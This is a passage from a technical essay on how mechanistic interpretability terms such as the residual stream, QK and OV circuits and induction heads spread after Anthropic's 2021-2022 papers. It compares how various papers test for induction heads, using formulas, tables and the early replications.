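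In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist used the stream's additive structure in a method called the logit lens. It multiplies the vector partway through the model by the unembedding, as though the model had finished, to get the next token the model would predict at that point. Elhage and colleagues, who popularised the term "residual stream", built on the same structure but mostly avoided studying the stream directly. They concluded that it was not the fundamental object to study. Since it is a sum of many components' outputs, they preferred to multiply out the weights and connect each component to the logits.

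There was also earlier research on attention heads, much of it on BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. Researchers had found BERT heads with simple patterns, such as attending to the previous token. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work from 2019 that linked attention to syntax, some of it by correlation and some by causal tests. Elhage and colleagues said their work differed mainly in its goal, since they wanted to explain the whole path from input to output and the earlier studies mostly described attention patterns.

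The closest precedent was mathematical. With the attention patterns frozen, each layer of an attention-only model passes its input through unchanged and adds the outputs of its heads. Two layers in sequence multiply out as follows, where 1 stands for passing the vector through and $h_1$ and $h_2$ for heads in the first and second layers:

$$\Big(1 + \sum h_2\Big)\Big(1 + \sum h_1\Big) = 1 + \sum h_1 + \sum h_2 + \sum\sum h_2 h_1$$

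Each term is one path from the input to the output. With 12 heads per layer, there is one path that skips every head, 24 through one head and 144 through two, or 169 in all. Dong and colleagues had derived the same structure in 2021 while studying which functions self-attention can express. Elhage and colleagues called this the most striking example of prior work on their mathematics. They claimed little mathematical novelty overall and assumed that some specialists already knew even the observations they had never seen in print.

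The framework's algebra therefore can't show that anything new spread, but the practice of using it to take a particular model apart could have. Newcomers may not know this history because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, popular tutorials often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

### How the terms travelled

Elhage and colleagues published their paper with exercises and a series of videos. Nanda, one of its authors, later recorded a three-hour read-through. He wrote in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the paper was long, dense and at times confusing, and that he wanted to point out which parts he thought did and did not replicate. Such a walkthrough is more likely than a citation to pass on the definitions, because viewers follow the derivations and hear an author's doubts about them.

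Software probably reached more people. Anthropic researchers inspected models with an in-house tool called Garcon. Nanda and Bloom (2022) offered outsiders *TransformerLens*, a public library for the same kind of work. They aimed it partly at people who didn't work at "an industry org with real infrastructure", and noted that many open problems needed only a small model and an online notebook.

The library adds hooks, which are named points in a model where a researcher can read or change an intermediate value during a run. In the original version, the names were the same for every architecture. Block numbering starts at zero, so the vector entering the sixth block was `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` and the vector leaving it was `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. The "resid" stands for the residual stream, so anyone who used these hooks used the term, whether or not they had read the 2021 paper.

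The newer version of TransformerLens has dropped "resid" from its default hook names. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the defaults now follow each model's own architecture, so `hook_resid_post` has become `hook_out`, and old code needs a compatibility mode. But TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* still describes these hook points as the residual stream into and out of a block, which is some evidence that the concept was more than a label in the code.

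Hooks give easier access to the residual stream than to QK and OV circuits. A model computes the stream, queries, keys and values every time it runs, so a hook can expose them. It never computes the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because using that product directly would be far slower. A researcher who wants the QK circuit has to build it from the weights, and one who only wants to see where a head attends can skip it. We might therefore expect "residual stream" to have spread further than "QK circuit" among people who learned from the software, though this is a guess based on the library's design, not on data about its users.

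The terms also spread as researchers moved between organizations. Researchers who had used the word "circuit" for vision models at OpenAI brought it to Anthropic. Nanda then took the newer vocabulary out of Anthropic. When Filan (2023) interviewed him about the 2021 and 2022 papers, he was working independently and about to join the language model interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nanda co-authored the 2021 paper, wrote a glossary of its terms, recorded the walkthrough, created the library and joined a competing company. Because one person did so much to spread the terms, different groups' shared terminology is weak evidence that they arrived at the same concepts independently.

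University courses show more clearly what happened to the definitions, because teachers have to write them out. In the Bau Lab's course, Loftus and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with introducing the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits. They pair it with a 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues, who worked at Meta and at universities in Barcelona and Groningen and wanted to unify the field's notation. Loftus and colleagues thought this was needed because notation still hadn't been standardised three years after the 2021 paper.

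The 2021 paper treats each token's vector as a column and puts matrices on its left, so the OV circuit is $W_O W_V$. The primer uses rows and puts matrices on the right, so the circuit is $W_V W_O$. Both describe the same operation, but anyone who copies a formula from one text into code that follows the other's convention will multiply the matrices in the wrong order.

Citation counts would be a poor measure of any of this, even from a good scholarly index. A paper that mentions the residual stream once in its introduction would add one citation, the same as a paper that recomputes composition between every pair of heads. The count would also miss some users. Nanda and Bloom ask people to cite their library, so someone who works with its residual stream hooks every day may never cite the paper behind them.

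### The residual stream

"Residual stream" has largely kept its original definition. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define it by the rule that each layer adds its output to the previous state. They unroll that rule into a sum and call the stream a communication channel, as Elhage and colleagues did. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose authors come from more than a dozen institutions, gives the same sum but splits each layer into two additions, so that the MLP reads a stream that already includes the attention heads' output. It also repeats the warning that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning.

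That warning matters when researchers compare two models. If either model's stream could be rotated without changing its behaviour, there is no reason to expect coordinate 12 in one to correspond to coordinate 12 in the other. Loftus and colleagues describe a paper by Dar, Geva and colleagues that deals with this by translating weights into scores over the vocabulary, which the two models share. Dar and colleagues used these scores to match the layers of two separately trained BERT models. Their results suggested that matched layers had similar functions, while matching by raw weights looked random, as we should expect if the stream has no privileged basis. They called the vocabulary scores "embedding space", which gives "embedding" another meaning.

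Writers repeat the caveat about layer normalisation less reliably. Layer normalisation divides by the stream's spread, $\sigma$, and this division is the only part that can't be merged into neighbouring weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* keeps the remaining factor and says that it reweights the components' contributions. Loftus and colleagues explain the merging but not the remaining factor, and tell students they can "lightly ignore" layer normalisation when building intuition.

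The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues shows how this can matter. To measure how much one layer raises a token's score, one should divide that layer's output by the spread of the complete final stream, because the model divides by that spread. The contributions then add up to the logits, apart from constant terms. The textbook's formula instead applies layer normalisation to the layer's output alone. Taken literally, this divides each output by its own spread, so a layer would get the same credit if its output were a hundredth of the size. The formula may only be shorthand, but a student who coded it as written would get misleading numbers.

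Later researchers have mostly kept the definition of the residual stream, but many now study its contents instead of the weights. Elhage and colleagues worked with the weights because they expected the stream's crowded contents to be unusually hard to interpret. Researchers now study those contents directly with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a crowded vector into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The change is reasonable given better tools, and it still depends on treating the stream as a sum.

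### The QK circuit

"QK circuit" had two meanings from the start. In the 2021 paper, it is strictly the whole path from a pair of tokens to an attention score, including the embedding. For a first-layer head, that path is the table of token pairs described earlier. For a later head, it also includes what earlier heads have written to the stream. Researchers also use the term for the matrix in the middle, $W_Q^T W_K$. Both meanings appear in the Bau Lab notes. Loftus and colleagues define it as the matrix, while Demidov and Goswami, writing for the same course six days later, describe the circuits as mapping input tokens to output tokens.

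The QK matrix became harder to apply when transformers changed how they handle position. Elhage and colleagues mostly left position out of their equations because there were several competing methods. Their own models added a position vector to the stream vector just before computing queries and keys, so one fixed matrix could still describe a head. One fixed matrix is not enough with rotary position embeddings, which many later models use, including Meta's Llama models.

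In a rotary model, a head first computes its query and key as usual. It then treats the 64 numbers in each as 32 pairs, which can be pictured as 32 arrows on a flat surface, and turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly from one token to the next and others slowly. If $R_i$ is the matrix that performs all the turns for position $i$, the query becomes $R_i W_Q x_i$ and the key becomes $R_j W_K x_j$. Their dot product is:

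$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_j$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R_i^T R_j$ turns the arrows back by position $i$ and forward by position $j$. Only the difference remains:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K x_j$$

The matrix between the two stream vectors now depends on how far apart the tokens are, so the head has a separate QK circuit for each distance instead of a single one.

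Suppose a head used a single pair that turned by 90 degrees per token, and its query and key arrows pointed the same way before turning. The score would be 1 if the tokens were at the same position, 0 if they were one apart and −1 if they were two apart. The score for the same two tokens would therefore change sign with distance. A pair that turned by only 0.001 radians per token would barely change the score at short range. The score would be 0.995 at 100 tokens apart and 0.54 at 1,000.

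An induction head has to recognise a match at almost any distance, so it should rely mainly on slow pairs, while a previous-token head can use fast pairs to pick out a particular distance. This fits the earlier finding that attention tends to depend only weakly on position in heads with high induction scores.

In a rotary model with a 2,048-token context, a head has 2,048 QK matrices, one for each distance between tokens. If one expanded QK table has about 2.5 billion entries, the full set has about 5 trillion. Only the cosine and sine of the angle for each of the 32 pairs of dimensions change with distance, so every matrix is a weighted sum of the same 64 matrices. The concept of a QK circuit therefore still applies, but a researcher who reports a single matrix for a rotary model has to say which distance it represents.

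This also affects tests of composition. Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition by multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a rotary model, one group could leave out the rotation and another could average over many distances. Both would call the result K-composition, but they could rank the same heads differently. Rotary models do avoid one source of confusion, because they don't add position information to the stream and so lack the position vectors that the Q-composition version of induction uses.

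Layer normalisation has a smaller effect on the QK circuit. Leaving aside constant terms, it divides each score by the spread of the stream at both positions:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

All the scores from position $i$ share $\sigma_i$, so $\sigma_i$ makes attention sharper or flatter without changing which position scores highest. But $\sigma_j$ differs between the positions that the head might attend to. If a previous-token head writes the same vector at two positions and $\sigma_j$ is twice as large at one of them, the vector adds half as much to the score there, a difference that can't be determined from the weights alone.

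Many newer models also share keys between heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, among the variants its basic equations leave out. In this design, several heads have their own query matrices but share key and value matrices. Each head still has its own QK circuit, $W_Q^{h\,T} W_K^{g}$, where $h$ is the head and $g$ is its group, but all the heads in the group read the same information from the tokens they might attend to. If the shared key matrix reads what a previous-token head wrote, every head in the group can use it. Several induction heads in one group would then be less independent of each other than the same number in GPT-2, and editing the shared key matrix would alter all of them. Removing one head's output would still affect only that head.

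In 2025, Anthropic's researchers extended the QK circuit by expressing attention scores in terms of learned features. The method uses the fact that the score is linear in each of its two stream vectors. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the stream at position $i$ as a sum of feature directions $u_a$, each multiplied by its strength there, $f_a(i)$. Substituting this description on both sides gives:

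$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^T W_Q^T W_K u_b$$

Each term measures how much a feature at the current position and a feature at the earlier position together contribute to attention. For a simple induction head, the largest term should pair "this token is A" with "the token before this one was A". If a head matches on something looser than the exact token, the features should show what it matches on. A table of token pairs could not show this in a large model, because by the later layers most of the head's input comes from other components rather than directly from the embedding.

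The expansion has drawbacks. With 100 active features on each side, it produces 10,000 pairs, and whatever the features fail to capture is left over as error. The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability between training runs as a known problem with sparse autoencoders. Two groups could agree exactly on a head's weights and still explain its attention with different features. The 2021 concept is more stable than the features, which other groups would need to reproduce.

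Among people who do this mathematics, "QK circuit" kept a precise definition as it spread, though they have had to revise it for newer models. Elsewhere its meaning has become looser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues as an example of QK circuits, which it describes only as query-key interactions that prioritise particular token positions. That description would fit almost any attention head. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues explains induction heads without using the term "QK circuit".

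### The OV circuit and composition

Newer architectures have changed the OV circuit less than the QK circuit. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys but not values, so a head still has one OV matrix that applies at every distance. Under grouped-query attention, heads in a group share a value matrix, but each keeps its own output matrix. The 2021 definition therefore needs only a change of labels.

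The related idea that heads write to the stream independently is now almost standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an attention layer's output as the sum of what its heads write. Loftus and colleagues ask students to explain why this agrees with the older stacked form, which seems a good way to make sure they learn the concept along with the notation.

Descriptions of what the OV circuit does are less careful. Demidov and Goswami write that it determines how the attended token influences the final prediction and that it directly affects the logits. This is accurate for a one-layer model, but in a deeper model a head's output may matter mainly because a later head reads it. For example, the OV circuit in a previous-token head writes information that an induction head later uses in its keys. Someone who looked only for an effect on the next word could conclude that the previous-token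 head does very little.

The term "composition" has lost precision in a similar way. van Duijn and colleagues describe V-composition as the case in which a later head takes an earlier head's output as its input, but this is true of all three kinds of composition. In V-composition, the later head reads that output through its value matrix, so the output changes what the head moves and not where it attends. Their accounts of Q- and K-composition keep this distinction, and they correctly explain that induction heads usually depend on K-composition.

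### Induction heads

Of the four terms, "induction head" has been used the most loosely as it has spread, even though it has a behavioural definition that anyone can test. It is now also the name of a synthetic task for testing new architectures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises the induction head circuit as two attention heads that cooperate to implement in-context learning, which makes a disputed claim about what the heads are for look like part of their definition.

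Demidov and Goswami give the 2022 definition and describe K-composition, but their informal explanation attributes the induction head's function to the previous-token head. They say that the previous-token head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed. The previous-token head only attends one position back and copies information about the token there, whether or not that token appears again.

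The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has a more consequential slip. In its formal description, an induction head given A B … A attends to the earlier A and copies the B after it. A few lines later, the textbook correctly says that the head attends to B. Suppose a researcher tests for induction heads by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens. In the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the current token is always 50 positions back, and the token after it is 49 back. A researcher following the first description would look for attention 50 positions back. They would find heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the same chapter lists as a separate type, and miss the induction heads.

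## Whether different tests pick out the same heads

Anthropic's researchers first identified induction heads from a model's weights and then, from 2022, by their behaviour on repeated random text. Most groups have since used some version of the behavioural test, but with different text, scores and cutoffs, so different heads in the same model can count as induction heads in two papers.

### From weights to behaviour

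The 2021 test uses eigenvalues. Take a head's OV circuit, expanded into a table $M$ that gives how much attending to each token raises every possible next token. For certain mixtures of tokens, written $v$, the table returns the same mixture multiplied by a number:

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue. If it is positive, attending to the mixture raises the scores of those same tokens, and if it is negative, attending to the mixture lowers them. A head that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. Olsson and colleagues summarised this as

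$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A head with eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 would score 4/6, or about 0.67.

A high value is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens and a head raised both tokens' logits by 1 whichever token it attended to. Every entry in $M$ would be 1 and the eigenvalues would be 2 and 0, so the head would get a perfect score without favouring the token it attended to.

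For prefix matching, the relevant table has a row for each current token and a column for each token that a previous-token head might have recorded. An induction head should have large entries on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. To calculate it, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on a sample text and measured how much each earlier head attended to the previous token. They then computed a table for each earlier head, summed the tables, giving more weight to heads that attended more to the previous token, and took the trace. So even this test relies partly on behaviour. It also covers only K-composition, so a head that works by Q-composition, as some appear to in GPT-2, could get a low score while behaving like other induction heads.

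This kind of analysis gets much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural definition. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, the query of a second-layer head can draw on the embedding or on any of the 12 first-layer heads, and so can its key, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. A third-layer head has 169 × 169 = 28,561 terms. MLP layers are a more serious obstacle, because their non-linear functions don't expand into a sum of this kind.

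The new scores agreed with the old measures in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues also computed the trace for heads in their large models, which had made a behavioural test necessary, but they reported the agreement only for the small ones.

### How the behavioural scores work

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start-of-text marker, and recorded where each head attended. To measure copying, they used a separate sample of 25 random tokens with no repeats, passed the head's output directly through the unembedding, and calculated how much of the resulting rise in logits went to the attended token. The copying score runs from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended one. They averaged each score over ten samples.

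The copying test checks whether a head copies what it attends to, but it uses text where induction has nothing to match, so the head may behave differently during induction. Olsson and colleagues also left the start marker out of this test by mistake. They warn that without the marker, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores on random text.

Later papers often use a simpler version of the prefix-matching score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, call it the induction score and compute it from a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice:

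$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If $N$ is 4, the text is A B C D A B C D, and the sum has three terms. From the second A, at position 5, it takes the attention to the first B, at position 2. From the second B it takes the attention to the first C, and from the second C the attention to the first D. If these values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then

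$$I = \frac{a_{5,2} + a_{6,3} + a_{7,4}}{3} = \frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7}{3} = 0.8$$

This calculation doesn't use the OV circuit, so a head would score 0.8 whether it copied the attended token, suppressed it or wrote something unrelated.

Verbal descriptions of the score are less reliable than the formula. Olsson and colleagues correctly say that the head should attend to the token that induction would predict next. But since a correction in September 2022, their paper has also described the attended token as one "followed by" the current token, which read literally is the token before the earlier A. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* first describes the attended token as the predicted next token and then as the earlier occurrence of the current token. The example heads shown by Olsson and colleagues do attend to the predicted next token,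 so their code was presumably right. But as with the slip in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, someone who reimplemented the test from the prose could select the wrong heads.

The score is also ambiguous when the sequence appears four times. A token in the second copy has one earlier successor to attend to, a token in the third has two, and a token in the fourth has three. That makes six attention values for every token in the sequence, but they can sum to at most three because each token's attention sums to one. If one averages all six values, as the published wording suggests, a perfect head scores 0.5. Olsson and colleagues report a score of 0.94 and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports scores of up to 0.98, so both must have added up the attention across earlier copies before averaging. Averaging the values separately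 would halve every score, which would leave a ranking of heads unchanged but could easily alter which heads pass a fixed cutoff.

Raw scores may not be comparable between papers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* found that about 3 per cent of heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 across heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model with the same number of heads. A cutoff of 0.3 would select about 31 of the 1,024 heads on the first set of numbers and most of them on the second. An average head seems unlikely to give a third of its attention to one token out of more than a thousand, so the published averages may be on a different scale from the formula.

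### Heads that pass one half of the test

Olsson and colleagues gave both scores for three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Of these heads, the literal copying head, which repeats text word for word, ranks first on copying but last on prefix matching, where the pattern-matching head ranks first. Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number labelled the line's category (0 meant a month followed by an animal). At the colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category.

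The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is better than it looks, because the scale starts at −1. If the rescaling is linear, 0.20 is 60 per cent of the way from raising only other tokens to raising only the attended one. The test also measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers.

Several groups have dropped the copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* justifies this with earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who pruned heads in ascending order of copying score and found that total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that copying is common among heads. Olsson and colleagues also treat copying as common, since they describe induction heads as a subset of copying heads. But the 2022 definition uses copying to exclude heads that attend to the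 right token and then do something other than copy it. Whether it is safe to drop that condition depends on how many such heads there are, which we can't infer from copying being common.

Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and that the link was strongest among the heads that matched prefixes best. A paper that selects only the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores is therefore probably selecting mostly heads that copy, but the risk of including heads that don't copy grows as it selects more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* calls its selections "behavioural induction heads" in a footnote, and says that identifying a true induction head requires checking the mechanism.

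### Six papers, six selection rules

After scoring the heads, a researcher still has to decide how many count as induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) takes the top 2 per cent across the whole model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* takes the top 2 per cent in each layer, with a minimum of one head per layer. The table compares these rules with those in four other papers.

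| Paper | Score | Test text | Heads selected | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Prefix matching and copying | 25 random tokens, four times (copying: once) | No cutoff; every head in the small models removed in turn | Output set to zero, attention patterns frozen |
| *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* | Prefix matching | 50 random tokens, four times | Top 1% and 3% | Output replaced by its mean |
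| Yin and Steinhardt | Prefix matching | 50 random tokens, twice | Top 2% as the reference set; 1% to 20% removed | Output replaced by its mean |
| *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* | Prefix matching | 500 random tokens, twice | Top 2% in each layer, at least one | Value output set to zero |
| *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* | Prefix matching | 50 random tokens, four times | Top 3%; also the top one to ten | Attention weights set to zero |
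| Bajaj and colleagues | Prefix matching | 1,000 common tokens, twice | Ranked list of 1 to 300 | Zero and mean |

Two of these papers study Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* counts the top 3 per cent, or 31 heads, as induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues show their main results after removing 100. Even if both papers ranked the heads identically, 69 heads would count as induction heads in one and not in the other. Bajaj and colleagues remove as many as 300 heads, or 29 per cent of the model's total.

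Applied to the same model, the rule from *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* would select 32 heads, almost as many as the top 3 per cent, but it would take exactly one from each layer, however many induction heads that layer had. If half the layers had none, 16 of the 32 would be mislabelled. Similar mislabelling seems to have occurred in the paper's own models. They have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer, so 2 per cent always rounds up to one head, which is actually between 4 and 8 per cent of the layer. In the models trained only on ordinary text, 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive score in the smallest model, 7 of 30 in the middle one and 12 of 30 in the largest. (Attention weights are never exactly zero, so "positive" presumably means visibly above zero.) Most of the heads removed as induction heads may therefore have done very little induction.

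Any percentage rule has a milder form of this problem, because it always selects some heads. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never form in a standard one-layer model, but a rule that selects the top 2 per cent of heads would still select some in such a model.

The test text can also change the ranking itself. The correct target is 24 positions back in a sequence of 25 tokens and 999 back in a sequence of 1,000. A head in a rotary model that matches well at short range could fail at long range, and so rank high in one paper and low in another. Using common words may also change the ranking, because a head may already associate them with particular neighbours. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most common tokens, while Bajaj and colleagues deliberately chose common ones. None of the six papers was designed to measure how much these choices affect the ranking.

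The ablation method doesn't affect which heads a paper selects, but it affects which heads appear important. Olsson and colleagues removed heads while freezing every attention pattern. If they removed a previous-token head this way, the induction head that depends on it would still attend to the right token, so the previous-token head would look less important than it is. With an ordinary ablation, the induction head would lose the information it needs to find its target.

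Setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and some of the damage may come from that alone. Replacing the output with its mean avoids this problem. Yin and Steinhardt used means for this reason, though they found that their conclusions also held under other methods. Papers use the term "mean ablation" for different procedures. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over the tasks they were studying, while *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* averaged it over unrelated passages of English. Bajaj and colleagues describe replacing a head's attention scores, not its output, with a mean.

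### Semantic induction heads

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo et al., 2024) extends the term "induction head" to heads that could not be found with the standard test. These "semantic induction heads" attend to one word and raise the logit of a different, related word. If a text mentions a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice", which modifies it, or "writing", which is what a pen is used for.

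In their test, a head must first attend to the starting word more than 2.2 times as strongly as to any other. They then use the head's OV circuit to calculate a relation index, which is how much the head raises the related word's logit as a share of the total rise among words already in the text. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, some heads scored close to 0.3 for the relation between a verb and its subject or object. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the scores stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven relations from knowledge graphs, such as "part of" and "used for", and found between 5 and 15 heads for each.

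These results suggest that some heads respond to relations between words. The evidence is weaker than the index scores suggest, because the index compares the related word only with other words in the text. A head could score well even if it promoted thousands of words absent from the text more strongly than the related word.

A semantic induction head also doesn't have to meet either half of the 2022 definition. It doesn't need to find an earlier copy of the current token, and it raises the logit of a word other than the one it attends to. Like an ordinary induction head, it retrieves something from earlier in the text. But the standard test uses random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning for these heads to respond to. A count of semantic induction heads can't confirm or contradict a count of induction heads in the same model.

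### Whether a head is the right thing to count

All these tests give a whole head one score, which works best if each head has one function. Olsson and colleagues' translation head has at least two, since the same weights match repeated random tokens and help translate between languages. They suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, in which case counting the two functions separately would be misleading. Some other combinations of functions are harder to explain this way.

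Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads (FV heads), whose output carries a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find FV heads, they gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced each head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer. In seven of 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both this test and induction score. In the other five, between 5 and 15 per cent of the induction heads were also FV heads.

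Although the two groups overlap little, FV heads also tended to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, so a list of the top 20 induction heads would leave most of them out, while a list of the top 100 could include many. Bajaj and colleagues' longer lists may therefore contain heads that Yin and Steinhardt would classify mainly as FV heads. To account for heads that score high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt also ran ablations that spared any induction head in the top 2 per cent by FV score, and the results changed their conclusions about what induction heads contribute to learning from examples.

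*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* compared removing the selected heads with blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, which left their other functions intact. On one word-pair task with ten examples, removing the top 3 per cent of heads lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points, and blocking this induction pattern lowered it by 17.2. On a task about repeated letters, the losses were 39.8 and 32.6 points. Induction seems to explain most of these heads' contribution to the letter task but just over half of it on the word task. The rest of the loss isn't a clean measure of the heads' other functions, because removing a head can also disrupt later layers.

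Sparse autoencoders could test the objection more directly. One trained on what attention heads write to the residual stream would break each head's output into features. If some of a head's features identified a token to copy and others marked the subject of a sentence, it would make more sense to say that the head takes part in induction than to call it an induction head, and to compare features rather than heads between models.

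Comparing autoencoder features instead of heads would solve one problem but bring back another, because the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Two groups that download the same model at least agree on where each head begins and ends. For now, the head is probably still the better unit for comparing results between groups, as long as researchers treat "induction" as something a head does to a measurable degree and don't assume it is all the head does.

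### What a direct comparison would need

The most useful experiment would run several tests on the same models and report how much the resulting lists of heads overlap. The tests should include prefix matching, copying, the weight-based trace, and measuring how removing each head affects the model's ability to continue repeated text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did part of this by trying more than one selection criterion in the same models. Small attention-only models would be a good starting point because all four tests work there, but the comparison would also have to cover the public models with MLP layers that outside groups study, such as Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B.

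The lists of heads from each test should be the same length, and their overlap should be compared with chance. Two random lists of 31 heads from 1,024 would share about one head. If two tests shared 25, groups using either could reasonably claim to be studying the same thing. If they shared five, the agreement would be well above chance, but most of the heads in one group's results would be missing from the other's. A correlation across all the heads would be less informative, because the many heads that score low on everything can dominate it. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on one for this reason.

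The pattern of disagreement would matter as much as its size. If the prefix-matching and copying lists agreed but the trace found different heads, groups would share a behaviour but not necessarily a circuit. If prefix matching and copying disagreed, papers that identify heads only by attention would need evidence that those heads also copy. If the lists agreed for the top ten heads but differed by the hundredth, much of the present disagreement would come from the choice of cutoff, which would be easy to fix.

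## Whether independent groups found the same mechanism

Anthropic's researchers claimed that language models contain heads with induction behaviour, that these heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and that models predict worse without them. An outside group can confirm any one of these claims without testing the other two. Many groups have confirmed that the heads exist. Far fewer have tested the link to previous-token heads, and the most detailed tests used two-layer models. Estimates of how much the heads matter vary widely depending on the model and how many heads researchers remove.

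### The two replications from 2022

Olsson and colleagues published two outside replications with their paper, both by researchers they had invited to comment. One was by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and the other was by Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam.

Scherlis reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only models, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To check what the heads did, he and his colleagues replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of its contribution survived:

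$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's loss with the head removed, with its scores idealised, or with nothing changed. If removing a head raised the loss by 0.10 and idealising its scores raised it by 0.035, the share recovered would be 65 per cent.

Forcing the previous-token head to attend only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent, so the head's name describes it almost completely. For the induction head, a rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches of the form A B … A recovered about 65 per cent. Also allowing matches on two tokens (A B C … A B) recovered a further 10 per cent. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from attention that these rules don't describe.

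Scherlis also reported that, in the weights, K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copied token identities into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK matrix translated them back so that they could match ordinary token embeddings. This confirms the circuit as well as the behaviour, but in the same kind of small model that Anthropic had used. The report is only a paragraph long and doesn't give the number of models.

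Lieberum tested only the behaviour, but in models that Anthropic had not trained. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another family of public models, a passage of Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated, and looked for heads that met the 2022 behavioural definition. He found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. In one head of GPT2-XL and one of GPT-Neo-2.7B, virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the right place.

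Lieberum called these "potential induction heads", which seems appropriately cautious. His text was ordinary English, so a head could have relied partly on which words commonly follow others, but that is unlikely to explain a head that finds the right position for nearly every token in a paragraph. He didn't report testing whether the heads relied on previous-token heads or what the models lost without them.

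### What the simple account left out

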